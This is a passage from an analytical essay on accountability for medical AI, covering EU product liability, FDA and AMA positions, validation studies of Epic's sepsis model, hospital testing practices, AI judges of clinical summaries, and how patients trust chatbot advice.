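The EU's revised Product Liability Directive, adopted in 2024, can force developers to disclose evidence in court. It treats software, including AI, as a product. It covers products that companies place on the market after 9 December 2026, which is also the deadline for member states to bring it into national law. An injured person must prove that the product was defective and caused the damage, but not that anyone was negligent.

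A patient could find this almost impossible without the developer's records. The directive therefore allows a court to order disclosure once the patient has presented enough facts and evidence to make the claim plausible. If the company fails to hand over relevant evidence, the court presumes the product was defective unless the company proves otherwise. The court can also presume a defect or a causal link if technical complexity makes proof excessively difficult and the patient shows that the defect or link is likely.

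If a CT system misses a tumour that was clearly visible on the scan, the patient's lawyer could ask for test results, including unpublished ones, on tumours of that type, and for a record of what changed in the system's latest version. The directive also covers makers of defective components, which could include the supplier of a foundation model. This matters when the device maker can't explain an error.

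The directive would help the patients in the Obermeyer case much less. It covers death, injury, and damage to property or data, so patients could not claim compensation just for being ranked unfairly. A patient who became seriously ill after missing out on the programme would have to link the illness to the score, and most patients would never know they had been scored. For faults like this, requiring developers to test the tool and disclose the results before selling it would protect patients better than a right to evidence afterwards.

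### The argument over accountability in October 2026

The FDA's discussion paper on generative devices raised the question of who should be accountable. Digital Health Insights (2026) lists questions about health systems' responsibilities after they start using a tool, and about vendors that do not own the foundation model their tool is built on.

According to Vaidya, provider groups commented in large numbers and want technology companies to be accountable for these devices. The American Hospital Association sent the FDA its recommendations on the last day for comments (AHA News, *AHA details recommendations to FDA on regulatory frameworks for GenAI-enabled medical devices*, 2026).

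Hospitals had taken a similar position in an earlier consultation on monitoring. MedTech Dive reports that they agreed that AI devices need monitoring once in use but thought manufacturers should do it, partly because many hospitals lack the resources. In December 2025, the AHA asked the FDA for standards for vendors and developers based on each device's risk.

This is reasonable for faults in the training data or an unannounced update, but less convincing for problems that arise in the hospital after installation. A developer may not know that a hospital has replaced its scanners, or that nurses on one ward have learned to silence the alarm. Hospitals also have a financial interest in someone else paying for the monitoring.

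The American Medical Association called for risk-based oversight in comments that it summarised in a press release. A few days earlier, it had published a more detailed, non-binding framework for AI agents that perform clinical tasks. Kallur's *American Medical Association Releases AI Governance Framework* explains that the framework assigns accountability according to each party's authority, control, knowledge of the risks and ability to prevent or reduce harm.

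These criteria work well on the cases above. The developer chose cost as the label and had the data to discover the bias, so it should answer for that choice. A health system that knew the score predicted cost but still used it to measure need should share the blame. If a hospital lowers the threshold on a sepsis alarm without hiring more nurses, it should answer for the alarms that nobody checks. A device maker that can't inspect its supplier's model can still decide whether to buy it, and can test it after updates and insist on notice of changes.

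In November, the association's policy-making body went further and decided that the vendor, manufacturer or distributor, not the physician, should be liable when a defective clinical AI product harms a patient, according to NewsBreak's *AMA Seeks Legal Protection for Doctors Who Reject AI Advice*. It will also seek legal protection for physicians who decline to use a tool or follow its recommendation. The policy fits the October criteria when the defect is hidden in the training data, but less well when the physician could easily have noticed the defect, for instance if the product recommends a drug that the patient's record lists as an allergy.

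### Cost, secrecy and misuse

Companies mostly worry about the burden of new duties. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce warned FDA that a badly calibrated framework could delay patients' access to useful tools and discourage investment. The technology trade association CTA has also urged FDA to avoid burdensome mandates, but it acknowledges that few established protocols specify who should monitor generative tools and how. That gap weakens the case against mandates a little, because patients may be harmed if no one is assigned to monitor the tools.

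Small developers have a fair complaint if the law requires the same paperwork for every tool, but some disclosures take little work. A developer that has tested its alarm at three thresholds already has the table of results. Comparing how sick different groups are at the same score takes more work, especially if the data don't record patients' race or income, so it makes sense to require that comparison first for tools used to ration care.

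Developers may also object that disclosure would reveal trade secrets. A developer that has spent years assembling a set of labelled scans has good reason not to give it to competitors. But hospitals need to know what the system predicts, which patients the developer tested it on, where it failed and how the thresholds work, and most of this would not let anyone copy the product. A failed test is not a trade secret just because it is embarrassing. Developers can give regulators confidential access to sensitive details, and the Product Liability Directive lets courts protect trade secrets during a case.

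Developers can also argue that users misuse their products. The maker of a cost model could say that it predicted costs accurately and that hospitals were wrong to treat predicted costs as a measure of need. This would be a good defence if the company had sold the model for planning budgets, but not if it had sold it for choosing patients for extra care, since misuse means going against the stated purpose. Stating clearly what a tool is not for therefore protects the developer as well as the patient.

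### Do developers have the standing to decide?

Developers are often best placed to know what a design choice will do. They can find out how many more cases a lower threshold would catch, or whether a different label would change who gets help. But this knowledge doesn't necessarily qualify them to make the value judgments involved in choosing a design. The developer of the sepsis alarm knows that the medium setting produces 180 fewer false alarms than the low one but misses five more cases. Nobody has given it the authority to decide whether that trade-off is right for a particular hospital's patients. It also has a commercial interest in the choice, because an alarm that rarely goes off may be easier to sell.

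Still, a developer can't avoid all of these choices, because a model has to predict something and an alarm needs a default setting. Leaving every choice to the hospital would not make the result legitimate either, since a hospital also has a budget to protect and its patients did not elect its managers.

The AMA wants doctors to be full partners at every stage, including design. They could tell a developer, for example, that a count of chronic illnesses is a crude measure of need. But doctors can't simply speak for patients. In the Japanese study of anticoagulants, patients' preferences differed from doctors'.

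Involving more people also takes skill. In *Bridging perspectives*, Yousefi Dahka and Koivumäki (2026) interviewed four doctors and five AI experts in Finland about what makes medical AI succeed. Both groups emphasized transparency most, but they sometimes misunderstood each other, and the study suggests a need for people who know both fields. Nine interviews can't establish how common such misunderstandings are, but a doctor and an engineer could plausibly agree to "predict risk" without noticing that one means the risk of getting sicker and the other means the risk of high medical costs.

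Developers can share the choice of a threshold more easily than the choice of a label, because a hospital can change a threshold after buying the system and change it back if the nurses can't cope. Changing a label usually means retraining the model, so developers have to consult patients and doctors who want a say in it before training starts, when only the developer knows there is a decision to make.

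## Can hospitals, outside auditors or other AI systems do the checking?

A hospital has its own patients' records, including what happened to those patients after an AI tool made a prediction. It can therefore do local validation, which means testing a system on the patients and records of the institution that will use it. The best-known American example involves a sepsis alarm made by Epic, the electronic health records supplier.

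### The sepsis alarm in Michigan

Epic released the first version of the Epic Sepsis Model in 2018, and hundreds of American hospitals installed it. The model is a fairly simple statistical formula that gives each patient a score between 0 and 100 and updates it every 15 minutes. Each hospital chooses the score that triggers an alert.

*External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (Wong, Otles and colleagues, 2021) tested the Epic Sepsis Model on 38,455 hospital stays at the University of Michigan's health system. The researchers set the alert at a score of 6, which was within Epic's recommended range, according to Healthcare IT News' *Research suggests Epic Sepsis Model is lacking in predictive power*. Some of the counts below were calculated by subtraction from the published totals.

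| | Sepsis | No sepsis |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Alert | 843 | 6,128 |
| No alert | 1,709 | 29,775 |

The model detected 843 of 2,552 sepsis cases, a sensitivity of 33%, so it missed two-thirds of them. Of its 6,971 alerts, 843 were right, a positive predictive value of 12%. Staff would have had to examine about eight patients to find one with sepsis.

Both figures change if the hospital moves the threshold, but the area under the curve (AUC) does not, because it measures how well the scores rank patients. The AUC is the chance that a randomly chosen stay with sepsis has a higher score than a randomly chosen stay without it. Random scores would give an AUC of 0.5, and a perfect model would give 1. The Epic model's AUC in Michigan was 0.63.

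An alert is most useful when clinicians have not yet acted. Only 183 of the stays with an alert, or one in 38, involved a patient with sepsis who did not get antibiotics in time.

Epic had reported an AUC of 0.76 to 0.83. The University of Michigan's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed* explains the gap. Epic had identified sepsis from billing codes, which hospitals use inconsistently, and had dated its onset to when a clinician intervened, for example by ordering antibiotics. The Michigan researchers used a clinical definition and excluded scores from after the clinician had intervened. Karandeep Singh, who led the work, said that Epic's analysis wasn't wrong and that the two sides defined sepsis differently. That is generous to Epic, but it shows how a developer's figure can be accurate and still be of little use to a hospital.

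The University of Michigan's *Widely used AI tool for early sepsis detection* (2024) describes a later study of about 77,000 adults in which timing mattered even more. The model's AUC was 0.87 over the whole hospital stay, 0.62 before patients met the criteria for sepsis, and 0.53 before anyone had ordered a blood culture. A hospital that calculated only the first figure would have concluded that the model was excellent at warning of sepsis. The researchers suspect that the model was picking up signs of clinicians' own concern, such as the tests they had ordered.

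### The second version

Epic released a new version of its sepsis prediction model in 2022. It combines many small decision trees, and hospitals can adjust it to their own past patients. Wong, Currey and colleagues (2026), in *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, tested it on 227,091 visits to four American health systems, all of which had adjusted it this way.

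| | Michigan | Oregon | Emory | MetroHealth |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Visits with sepsis | 4.1% | 6.4% | 3.5% | 1.8% |
| AUC | 0.82 | 0.85 | 0.90 | 0.92 |
| Alert threshold that catches 60% of cases | 14 | 29 | 37 | 35 |
| Alerts that were right | 13% | 26% | 25% | 20% |
| Median warning before sepsis | 7.3 hours | 10.3 hours | 1.9 hours | 4.2 hours |

The new version is clearly better than the old one, which had AUCs between 0.65 and 0.84 when run silently on the same patients. Epic's own figures for the new version, 0.83 to 0.86, were close to what the researchers found.

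The differences between the four health systems are the best argument for local validation. To catch 60% of cases, Michigan had to set its alert threshold at 14 and Emory at 37. If Michigan had copied Emory's threshold, it would have caught fewer cases without knowing it. MetroHealth had the highest AUC, but a smaller share of its alerts were correct than in Oregon because sepsis was much rarer there, so more patients without sepsis could trigger false alarms.

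Some problems only show up in a hospital's routines. The model is unreliable in the first hour unless a blood count is available, so the researchers followed Epic's advice and ignored those early scores. This left 30% of sepsis cases in Michigan without a usable prediction before sepsis began, compared with 10% at Emory. A hospital with a slow laboratory would get fewer usable early predictions from the same software.

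False alarms also remain common. If every score above the threshold triggered an alert, staff would have to deal with or silence 21 to 35 alerts for each case of sepsis that began within 12 hours. The study did not measure whether the alarm saved lives. It also counted only patients who eventually had cultures taken and received antibiotics, so sepsis that doctors never recognised was not recorded as either a detection or a miss.

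### Testing before anyone sees the alerts

Mass General Brigham, a hospital group in Massachusetts, tested the new version before deciding whether to use it. Dutta, McMurry and colleagues describe the test in *Performance of a Sepsis Prediction Model Across Different Sepsis Definitions* (2026). The group trained the model on about 250,000 of its own past visits, then ran it for more than five months. During that time the record system stored the scores but did not show them to clinicians, a practice FDA calls shadow deployment.

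The group compared the same scores for the same patients with three standard definitions of sepsis. The definition behind American hospital quality reports gave 2,366 cases and an AUC of 0.94. The one most common in research gave 5,832 cases and an AUC of 0.89, and a third, designed for public health surveillance, gave 3,881 cases and an AUC of 0.85. Choosing a definition involves deciding which patients the alarm is for, so it is partly a value judgment. A hospital that mainly wants better quality reports may choose differently from one that wants earlier treatment.

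The result also depends on which patients the test includes. About two-thirds of the visits were by people the emergency department sent home, most of whom were easy to tell apart from patients with sepsis. Among patients admitted from the emergency department, the AUC on the research definition fell from 0.89 to 0.75. It was also 0.75 when the researchers used only scores from before the first order for lactate, a blood test doctors use when they suspect sepsis. These figures are more relevant than the 0.89 to a hospital that wants to use the alarm on its wards.

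Good evidence does not always change what hospitals do. In August 2025, four years after the first Michigan study, more than 100 healthcare organisations still used the original model, while 95 had the new one. Some may have had good reasons to keep the original, since *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis* notes that outside tests of it produced AUCs from 0.47 to 0.83. But a hospital cannot know where in that range the model's performance on its own patients falls without testing it.

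### How many hospitals test their tools?

The most widely quoted figures come from a Health Affairs study led by Paige Nong of the University of Minnesota, which analysed a 2023 survey of 2,425 hospitals. *New study analyzes hospitals’ use of AI-assisted predictive tools for accuracy* (McDill, 2025) reports that 65% of hospitals used predictive models. Of those, 61% had evaluated them for accuracy and 44% for bias, using local data according to MedTech Dive.

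These figures probably understate how careful hospitals say they are. *Hospital Trends in the Use, Evaluation, and Governance of Predictive AI, 2023-2024* (Chang, Owusu-Mensah and colleagues, 2025), a federal report on the same survey, separates hospitals that tested all or most of their models from those that tested only some or a few. In 2023, 44% had tested all or most of their models for bias, and another 29% had tested some or a few. The well-known 44% figure therefore seems to leave out the hospitals that tested only some or a few of their models.

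By 2024, 71% of the hospitals using predictive models said they had tested all or most of them for accuracy, and 57% for bias. These rates differed widely between hospitals that belong to a larger system and independent ones.

| Tested all or most models, 2024 | System hospitals | Independent hospitals |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Accuracy | 76% | 41% |
| Bias | 62% | 31% |
| Monitoring after installation | 62% | 38% |

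These findings are self-reported, usually by the hospital's head of information technology, and only about half of hospitals responded. Hospitals reported what share of their models had been "evaluated" on local data but weren't asked how, so one could give the same answer after looking through 50 records as after a study like the one in Michigan. About one in six or seven didn't know whether anyone had tested for accuracy, which is worrying because the survey went to the person who should know most about the software.

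The evaluation questions also covered only predictive models, and hospitals are now adopting generative AI faster. The share of hospitals using generative AI rose from 32% in 2024 to 77% in 2025 (Richwine, Everson and Nong, 2026, *Generative AI adoption is more widespread than predictive AI at US hospitals*). The most common use is writing clinical notes from recordings of consultations. Nobody can calculate an AUC for a clinical note, so experience with sepsis alarms may not help hospitals much with these tools.

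### What small hospitals can afford

In September 2025, the Joint Commission, which accredits American hospitals, and the Coalition for Health AI (CHAI), an industry group, published guidance on the responsible use of AI. Its elements include governance structures, data security, ongoing quality monitoring and voluntary reporting, according to Becker's Hospital Review's *Joint Commission issues AI guidance for healthcare organizations*. The guidance also recommends local validation, according to ASHE's *Joint Commission unveils first AI guidance*.

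I. Glenn Cohen and colleagues responded in the Journal of the American Medical Association that the guidance was a good start but put too much of the burden on individual hospitals. Cohen told the Harvard Gazette that, according to people at major hospital systems, properly vetting a complex new algorithm and its implementation can cost $300,000 to $500,000. Most American hospitals are small community hospitals. Cohen expects that many hospital systems could not follow the guidance if they took it seriously, and would have to decide whether to use AI at all.

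Cohen's figure is second-hand and applies to complex tools. In the survey by Richwine and colleagues, hospitals with AI used it for 9.4 different purposes on average. Even at the lower end of Cohen's figure, $300,000 per tool, vetting one tool for each purpose would cost about $2.8 million.

Small hospitals also have too few patients to measure an alarm's accuracy precisely, and more money would not solve that. Mass General Brigham includes two critical access hospitals, which are very small and mostly remote. Over more than five months, the two together had between 19 and 102 sepsis cases, depending on the definition. If a hospital has 20 cases and its alarm catches 12 of them, the alarm's true sensitivity could be anywhere from about 36%, which is poor, to 81%, which is very good.

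A small hospital can still check some things well. After 1,000 visits it would know how often the alarm goes off to within two or three percentage points, because every patient counts towards that figure, not only those with sepsis. It could also track how many patients have a blood count within the first hour, and check that the software reads the right fields in the record. These checks are cheap and would catch a badly installed system. The hospital would have to rely on others to find out how many sepsis cases the alarm misses.

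Cohen also worries about fairness between hospitals. AI might help most where specialists are scarce, but hospitals there often cannot afford to vet it. Developers may train models on data from patients whose own hospitals will never be able to use those models. But lowering the standard for small hospitals would expose their patients to tools that nobody had tested on people like them. Cohen would prefer more central evaluation and more sharing of results, which seems right given the numbers above.

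### Accreditation and named officers

The guidance is voluntary, as the law firm Fenwick notes in *Joint Commission and CHAI Release Guidance on Responsible Use of AI*, and the Joint Commission calls it "an initial, high-level document". But the Joint Commission has more influence than most bodies that issue guidance, because hospitals depend heavily on accreditation to bill Medicare and Medicaid, the main public insurance programmes. Cohen thinks the Joint Commission may eventually make AI rules part of accreditation.

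It took a smaller step in June 2026, when it launched a voluntary certification for organisations that use AI responsibly. HIT Consultant (2026) lists the five areas it covers: governance, data management, reducing risk and bias, monitoring and validating safety, and transparency and training. These mostly concern how a hospital organises its work. A certificate could show that a hospital has a committee that reviews its sepsis alarm every quarter, but the alarm may still perform poorly if the committee checks only the AUC for the whole stay.

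Hospitals often spread responsibility for checking AI across several groups. In the 2024 survey, 74% of hospitals using predictive models said that more than one person or group was accountable for evaluating them, and a quarter named four. Chang and colleagues compare this to banks, where front-line staff, risk managers and internal auditors all check financial models. This arrangement works if each group has a separate task, but if several groups are responsible for the same task, each may assume that another has done it.

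England avoids this by requiring a named Clinical Safety Officer, who must be a registered clinician, to sign off health software used in the National Health Service. If the software harms someone, an investigator knows whom to ask and can find out what evidence that person had. A clinician is also better placed than an IT manager to see that a sepsis alert is useless if the patient is already on antibiotics when it arrives. But a clinician may still miss a flaw in how a developer has defined sepsis, and an officer who had only the developer's figures would probably have approved the first Epic model. The officer therefore needs a statistician's help and the authority to refuse approval.

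### Outside auditors and assurance laboratories

The Biden administration wanted to share the work through "assurance labs", private organisations that would work with the government to test algorithms against agreed standards, so that hospitals could rely on the results. According to Cohen, the Trump administration agrees there is a problem but has signalled that it doesn't like this solution.

Sharing the work could save hospitals a lot of money. If 100 hospitals each spend $300,000 to vet the same tool, they spend $30 million in total. Suppose three-quarters of the work is the same everywhere (an invented share). A laboratory could do that part once for $225,000, and each hospital would do the rest for $75,000. The total would fall to about $7.7 million, or $77,000 per hospital. That is still a lot for a small hospital, and the local part can't be skipped. A laboratory would have needed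 data from both Michigan and Emory to recommend thresholds of 14 for Michigan and 37 for Emory.

A laboratory needs access to the model's scores, the patients' records and an account of how the developer defined the outcome. Epic gives its customers full details of how it developed the new model, as Dutta and colleagues note, so an auditor who is not a customer is at a disadvantage. Patients' privacy also makes records hard to share. In the 2026 study, each of the four health systems avoided this problem by running the same analysis on its own patients, and Wong and colleagues pooled only the results. A laboratory could write the analysis program and send it to hundreds of hospitals, including small ones that could not have written it themselves.

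If developers pay for tests of their AI systems and choose the laboratory, a strict laboratory will lose business to a lenient one. European notified bodies, which manufacturers choose and pay, have the same incentive to be lenient. If hospitals pay, each has a reason to wait for another to pay first. One solution would be to charge developers a fee but let a public body or a group of hospitals assign the laboratory. The laboratory should also have to publish failed tests, because otherwise a developer could keep paying for tests until its system passed.

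University researchers have done much of this work so far, often with grants. For example, Cisco, the National Science Foundation and a University of Michigan programme supported the 2024 study of Epic's model. This arrangement gives researchers some independence from the developer, but the work is slow and nobody is obliged to do it. The first Michigan study appeared about three years after Epic released the original model. The first large study of the new version across several health systems appeared more than three years after that version's release, when 731 hospitals were using it.

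### How one AI system judges another

Generative AI creates more text than people can check. A hospital that uses it to write notes may produce thousands a week, and a clinician can take over an hour to carefully label a single AI-written summary. Developers have therefore started to use a second language model to judge the text.

The judge receives the original record, the summary and an instruction such as "rate how complete this summary is from 1 to 5". It returns a score and usually a short explanation. Before relying on the judge, the developer has experts score a sample of the same summaries and rewrites the instruction until the judge's scores are close enough to the experts' scores.

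Borisov, Burtsev and colleagues (2026), in *Key aspects of fine-tuning and applying LLM-as-a-judge for clinical data summaries*, tested AI systems as checkers in Moscow. Six language models each summarised the records of 30 patients for a radiologist about to read an abdominal CT scan, producing 180 summaries. Eighteen radiologists scored them in groups of three, and each group had to agree on a score. Six models then judged the same summaries. One of them, Qwen3-32B, had written some of the summaries it judged.

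The researchers measured agreement with Kendall's coefficient of concordance, which runs from 0 to 1. For ratings on a five-point scale, agreement between the judges and the radiologists was 0.61 to 0.76 for relevance and 0.61 to 0.73 for completeness, which the researchers call moderate to high. Agreement on whether a summary contained a hallucination was lower, at 0.37 to 0.55.

If two raters never give tied scores, the coefficient averages about 0.5 even when their ratings are unrelated, so 0.76 is less impressive than it sounds. Ties can pull the coefficient down, and a yes-or-no question produces many ties, so the figures for hallucinations may make the judges look worse than they were. The number of hallucinations each judge caught and the number of false alarms it raised would have been more useful.

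The paper's examples show both kinds of error. One summary stated that a patient abused alcohol, which was not in the record, and the judge did not flag it. In another case, the judge wrongly reported that the record contained no X-ray from April 2025. A judge also flagged the phrase "non-small cell lung cancer" because the diagnosis code in the record stood only for a malignant lung tumour. It missed the more detailed diagnosis of squamous cell carcinoma, which is a type of non-small cell lung cancer. But a judge did detect an invented cough and fever in one summary. Borisov and colleagues advise against using such judges to look for hallucinations, especially in complicated medical texts.

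That advice may be too broad. The judges were open models that could run on two graphics cards, and they had to compare each summary with a record of 2,000 to 4,600 words. An adapted version of GPT-4 did much better in the Stanford work on citations, but its task was easier because it only had to decide whether a source supported a particular statement. A hospital could give its judge a similar task by splitting each summary into separate claims and having the judge look for each one in the record. The hospital would still have to test whether this worked on its own records.

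### What a judge cannot settle

The judges were also inconsistent about how much a fault mattered. On different scales, one of them gave the same summary 3 out of 4, 4 out of 5 and 6 out of 7 for completeness, but only 4 out of 10, even though it listed the same omissions each time. More detailed instructions did not help. The judges usually agreed best with the radiologists when the instructions described only the two ends of the scale, and agreement tended to fall when the instructions described every point.

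The radiologists also disagreed about what mattered. Those who mainly saw cancer patients wanted the summary to include past treatments and the number of cycles, which a radiologist reading routine screening scans would consider clutter. Some wanted a list of the patient's medicines and others did not. No judge can settle this by reading the record more carefully, because different doctors need different information. The people who will use the summaries have to decide what belongs in them before a judge can check whether they include it.

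Even an imperfect AI judge can save work. Suppose that 50 of 1,000 summaries contain a serious error, and that the judge catches 30 of these and wrongly flags 95 of the others (all invented figures). Staff then read 125 summaries instead of 1,000, but 20 serious errors remain among the 875 that the judge passed. The hospital can't learn this from the judge, or from a second judge with the same blind spots. People have to read some of the passed summaries too, and they would need to read about 120, chosen at random, for a 95% chance of finding at least one of the 20 errors.

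## What can patients check, and what reasons are they owed?

Many patients now consult an AI system before they see a doctor. OpenAI began rolling out ChatGPT Health in January 2026. *Personal Health Large Language Models and the Negotiation of Medical Authority* (Xie, Liu and Liu, 2026) describes a growing class of products that combine what users type with data from their wearable devices and, if they agree, their medical records. The FDA counts software that advises patients as a medical device, but no professional reads a chatbot's answer before the patient does, so at that point only the patient can check it.

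### Chatbots alone, and people using them

Bean, Payne and colleagues (2026), in *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public*, tested how well 1,298 UK adults assessed medical cases with and without a language model. Each participant read one or two of ten invented cases, written as if they were happening to the reader. They chose what to do, on a five-step scale from self-care to calling an ambulance, and listed the conditions they had in mind. Three doctors had agreed on the best step for each case, and four others had listed the relevant conditions. Some participants used GPT-4o, Llama 3 or Command R+. The rest used whatever they would normally use at home, mostly a search engine or a trusted website such as the NHS's.

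The researchers also gave the full cases directly to the models.

| | Named a relevant condition | Chose the right step |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Models alone | 94.9% | 56.3% |
| People using the models | under 34.5% | under 44.2% |

People who did not use a language model were better at naming a relevant condition, with 1.76 times the odds of those who did. For example, if a third of the model users named one, just under half of the others would have. The two groups did about equally well at choosing what to do.

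Part of the problem was what people told the models. The models' replies in conversation included a relevant condition only about 69% of the time. Of the 30 conversations the researchers read, 16 began with incomplete information, although the participants had a full description of the case. The missing details came up later in seven of those 16. Wording also mattered. Two people described almost the same signs of a bleed around the brain, but one got the correct advice to seek emergency care and the other got advice to lie down in a dark room.

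Participants also had trouble choosing among the models' suggestions. The models suggested an average of 2.21 conditions per conversation, and 34% of these were right. Of the conditions participants finally listed, 38.7% were right. Picking suggestions at random would have given about 34%, so participants filtered out very few of the wrong ones. A few did better. One seems to have used a good check, deliberately holding back some information and then testing the model's suggestions against it.

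A lack of medical knowledge can't explain most of the failures to name a condition, since these models were right 95% of the time when they had the whole case. Newer models know more medicine than these, which date from 2024, but they would help mainly if they were better at asking for the missing symptom and at making clear which suggestion to take seriously. Developers can't establish this with exam questions, because on some cases a model scored above 80% on related questions while its users scored below 20%. Simulated patients are not a much better test. When GPT-4o played the patient, it named a relevant condition 60.7% of the time, and its scores did not predict which cases real people would find hard.

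The trial may not be a good guide to how people behave when they are ill, because the researchers paid participants £2.25 each to imagine an illness. Someone with real symptoms has a stronger reason to describe them fully, but may also be frightened and has no written description to copy from.

### Can people tell a bad answer from a good one?

In *People over trust AI-generated medical responses* (2024), Shekar, Pataranutaporn and colleagues studied the answers separately from the conversation. NEJM AI published the study in 2025 as *People Overtrust AI-Generated Medical Advice despite Low Accuracy*. The researchers took 150 questions that patients had asked doctors on the website HealthTap and had a language model answer them too. Four physicians rated the AI answers for accuracy. Three groups of about 100 people then read a selection of the doctors' answers, accurate AI answers and less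 accurate AI answers.

The first group tried to guess whether a doctor or an AI system had written each answer. They were right about half the time, no better than chance, yet they rated their confidence at almost 4 out of 5. The second group did not know who had written the answers. They rated the accurate AI answers as more valid, trustworthy and complete than the doctors' answers, and the less accurate AI answers about the same as the doctors'. They also said they were likely to follow the less accurate advice, including advice that could harm them or send them to hospital unnecessarily.

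This is worrying, but "low accuracy" covers milder faults than the headlines about the study suggest. The physicians rated whether each answer was accurate as "yes", "maybe" or "no". Three ratings of "maybe" and one of "yes" were enough to put an answer in the low group, so some of the answers there may have been only doubtful. The doctors' answers were also short forum replies, some of them hard to follow. People who preferred the AI system's prose to those replies might not prefer it to a conversation with their own doctor.

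People in the third group trusted accurate AI answers more when labels led them to think a doctor had written them. According to DHInsights' *MIT study finds patients trust AI medical advice more than doctors* (2025), the label "doctor assisted by AI" did not raise ratings above those for a doctor alone.

Xu, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Explainable AI as a Double-Edged Sword in Dermatology*, measured accuracy against a clearer standard. They showed 623 people without medical training 12 photographs each and asked whether each showed a melanoma (a dangerous skin cancer) or a harmless mole. An AI system gave its own verdict on each photograph and was right about 10 of the 12. Its help raised people's accuracy from 69.7% to 75.8%. The effect depended on whether the system was right and on what it displayed along with its verdict. The figures below are changes in percentage points.

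| What people saw | AI right | AI wrong |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Verdict and confidence only | +8.6 | −14.6 |
| Heat map | +9.5 | −15.3 |
| Similar images | +10.9 | −17.0 |
| Explanation by a language model | +13.4 | −21.1 |

The written explanations made people follow the system more, whether or not it was right. They rarely described features that were not in the picture, but they often relied on vague criteria, such as the two halves of a mole not matching, which can also be true of a harmless mole.

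On average, this extra deference made people more accurate. If the effects in the table stayed the same for a better or worse system, a written explanation would improve people's accuracy whenever the system was right more than about 61% of the time, the point at which gains of 13.4 and losses of 21.1 cancel out. The system in the trial was right 83% of the time. But this average gives a missed melanoma and an unnecessary scare equal weight, and most of the improvement came from people recognising harmless moles. A person with melanoma also cannot tell whether the system is wrong about their case.

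### Doctors, students and the order of answers

The same researchers gave 153 primary care physicians the harder task of naming the skin disease in a photograph. According to Columbia DBMI's *The Persuasively Misinformed Patient*, the physicians' accuracy held steady even when the AI system was wrong and gave a convincing explanation. Zewe, in *The benefits of medical AI assistance vary based on user expertise*, reports that they did best when the AI gave its answer without an explanation.

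Comparing physicians with medical students is a better test of whether training protects against wrong AI advice than comparing physicians with laypeople. Columbia DBMI reports that 320 medical students who did the physicians' task deferred to wrong advice more than the physicians did, which suggests that experience helps. Xu and colleagues warn against comparing the physicians directly with the laypeople. Without AI, the physicians put the right disease first only 11.5% of the time, while the laypeople were right about 70% of the time, so wrong advice could lower the laypeople's accuracy much further.

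Some participants in each group saw the AI system's verdict before giving their own, and others gave their own first. When the system was wrong, both laypeople and physicians did worse if they had seen its verdict first. The trial by Everett and colleagues could not have detected this problem, because it had no planted errors.

Patients could protect themselves a little by writing down their symptoms and worries before asking a chatbot. Writing down a first guess at the diagnosis would help less. Zewe reports that the people who deferred most to the AI system were also the least accurate without it, so their guesses would often be a poor check on its answer.

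### What patients know best

Patients do much better when they check facts about themselves. They know whether they take the tablets on their list, whether a drug made them ill last year and whether anyone is at home to help them after an operation. Xie and colleagues imagine a person with diabetes whose chatbot recommends more insulin based on data from a glucose monitor. The doctor advises against it because of recent episodes of dangerously low blood sugar that the data do not show. In practice, the doctor may have learned of these episodes from the patient.

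Wrong inputs are probably common enough to make it worthwhile for patients to check them. As an invented example, suppose a tool uses 12 facts from a patient's record, and each has a 5% chance of being wrong or out of date. If the errors are unrelated, 46% of patients would have at least one wrong fact. A patient who sees a list of the 12 facts could find most of these errors in a few minutes, without knowing anything about the model.

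The facts have to be ones a patient would recognise. Du, Paluch and colleagues (2024), in *Exploring patient trust in clinical advice from AI-driven LLMs like ChatGPT*, watched one patient ask GPT-4 about years of neck pain while a doctor looked on. GPT-4 suggested ibuprofen, which seemed right to the patient until the doctor said it was wrong because constant use would make the drug less effective. The patient accepted this, but Du and colleagues warn that nobody verified the doctor's claim either. The patient could describe the pain but couldn't check either piece of advice, and chose to trust the licensed doctor. That was reasonable, since a doctor can ask further questions and examine the neck, and answers to a professional body for bad advice.

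Patients also know best what they want from treatment, as the choice about the anticoagulant showed. To use that knowledge, they need to see how a recommendation relates to what they want.

### Three kinds of justification

Muralidharan and colleagues argue that doctors owe patients this connection, and that a reliable AI system does not provide it. They separate three notions of justification:

- **Epistemic justification** is about beliefs. A doctor has it for the claim that chemotherapy would add six months to a patient's life if good evidence or a reliable method supports the claim.
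- **Normative justification** is about actions. A treatment has it if it meets the right standards, which include the patient's own values.
- **Interpersonal justification** is something one person gives another. The doctor lays out the considerations so that the patient can see why they favour the treatment.

They offer two reasons for thinking patients need all three. One is that the same treatment can be good for one person and bad for another. In their example, Hal and Sal are equally ill with cancer and have three weeks to live. Chemotherapy would give each another six months, with a lot of suffering. Hal has settled his affairs, but Sal's daughter is due to give birth in six months, so only Sal would plausibly benefit. Doctors are more likely to judge correctly whether a treatment would benefit a patient if they discuss it with the patient.

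The other reason is respect for the patient's authority over her own body. Suppose a doctor says, "Trust me, I have known you for the past thirty years," and recommends a treatment without discussing it. The doctor is right that the treatment fits the patient's values, and she has good grounds to believe it. Muralidharan and colleagues think the doctor has still wronged her by taking over a decision that was hers.

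Muralidharan and colleagues doubt that developers could solve the problem by asking patients about their values and feeding the answers into the system. A questionnaire long enough to capture everything relevant would be impractical, they argue, and a short one would miss things like the birth of a grandchild. Values can also change suddenly. A patient who did not want six more months of suffering might change her mind if she learned that her daughter was pregnant.

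### Do human doctors give reasons?

One objection is that patients rarely get full reasons from human doctors, and if they accept this, it seems unfair to demand more from software. In a short appointment, a doctor may say only that a drug "works well for people your age". Doctors sometimes can't explain a hunch, and the reason they give may not be the one behind their decision.

The objection is partly right. Requiring a full account of every recommendation for every patient would be a mistake, and most patients would not want one. But Muralidharan and colleagues require only that the patient have the information she would need to work out how the decision fits her values. They also do not require the stated reasons to be the ones that produced the recommendation, so they hold doctors and software to the same standard on this point.

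A patient can also ask a doctor to explain whether her own priorities change the advice, for example if she is more afraid of nausea than of dying a month sooner. A doctor who has only an opaque ranking to rely on can't explain this to her. Many doctors are too busy for this conversation, but that is a fault in their working conditions and doesn't show that patients have no claim to it.

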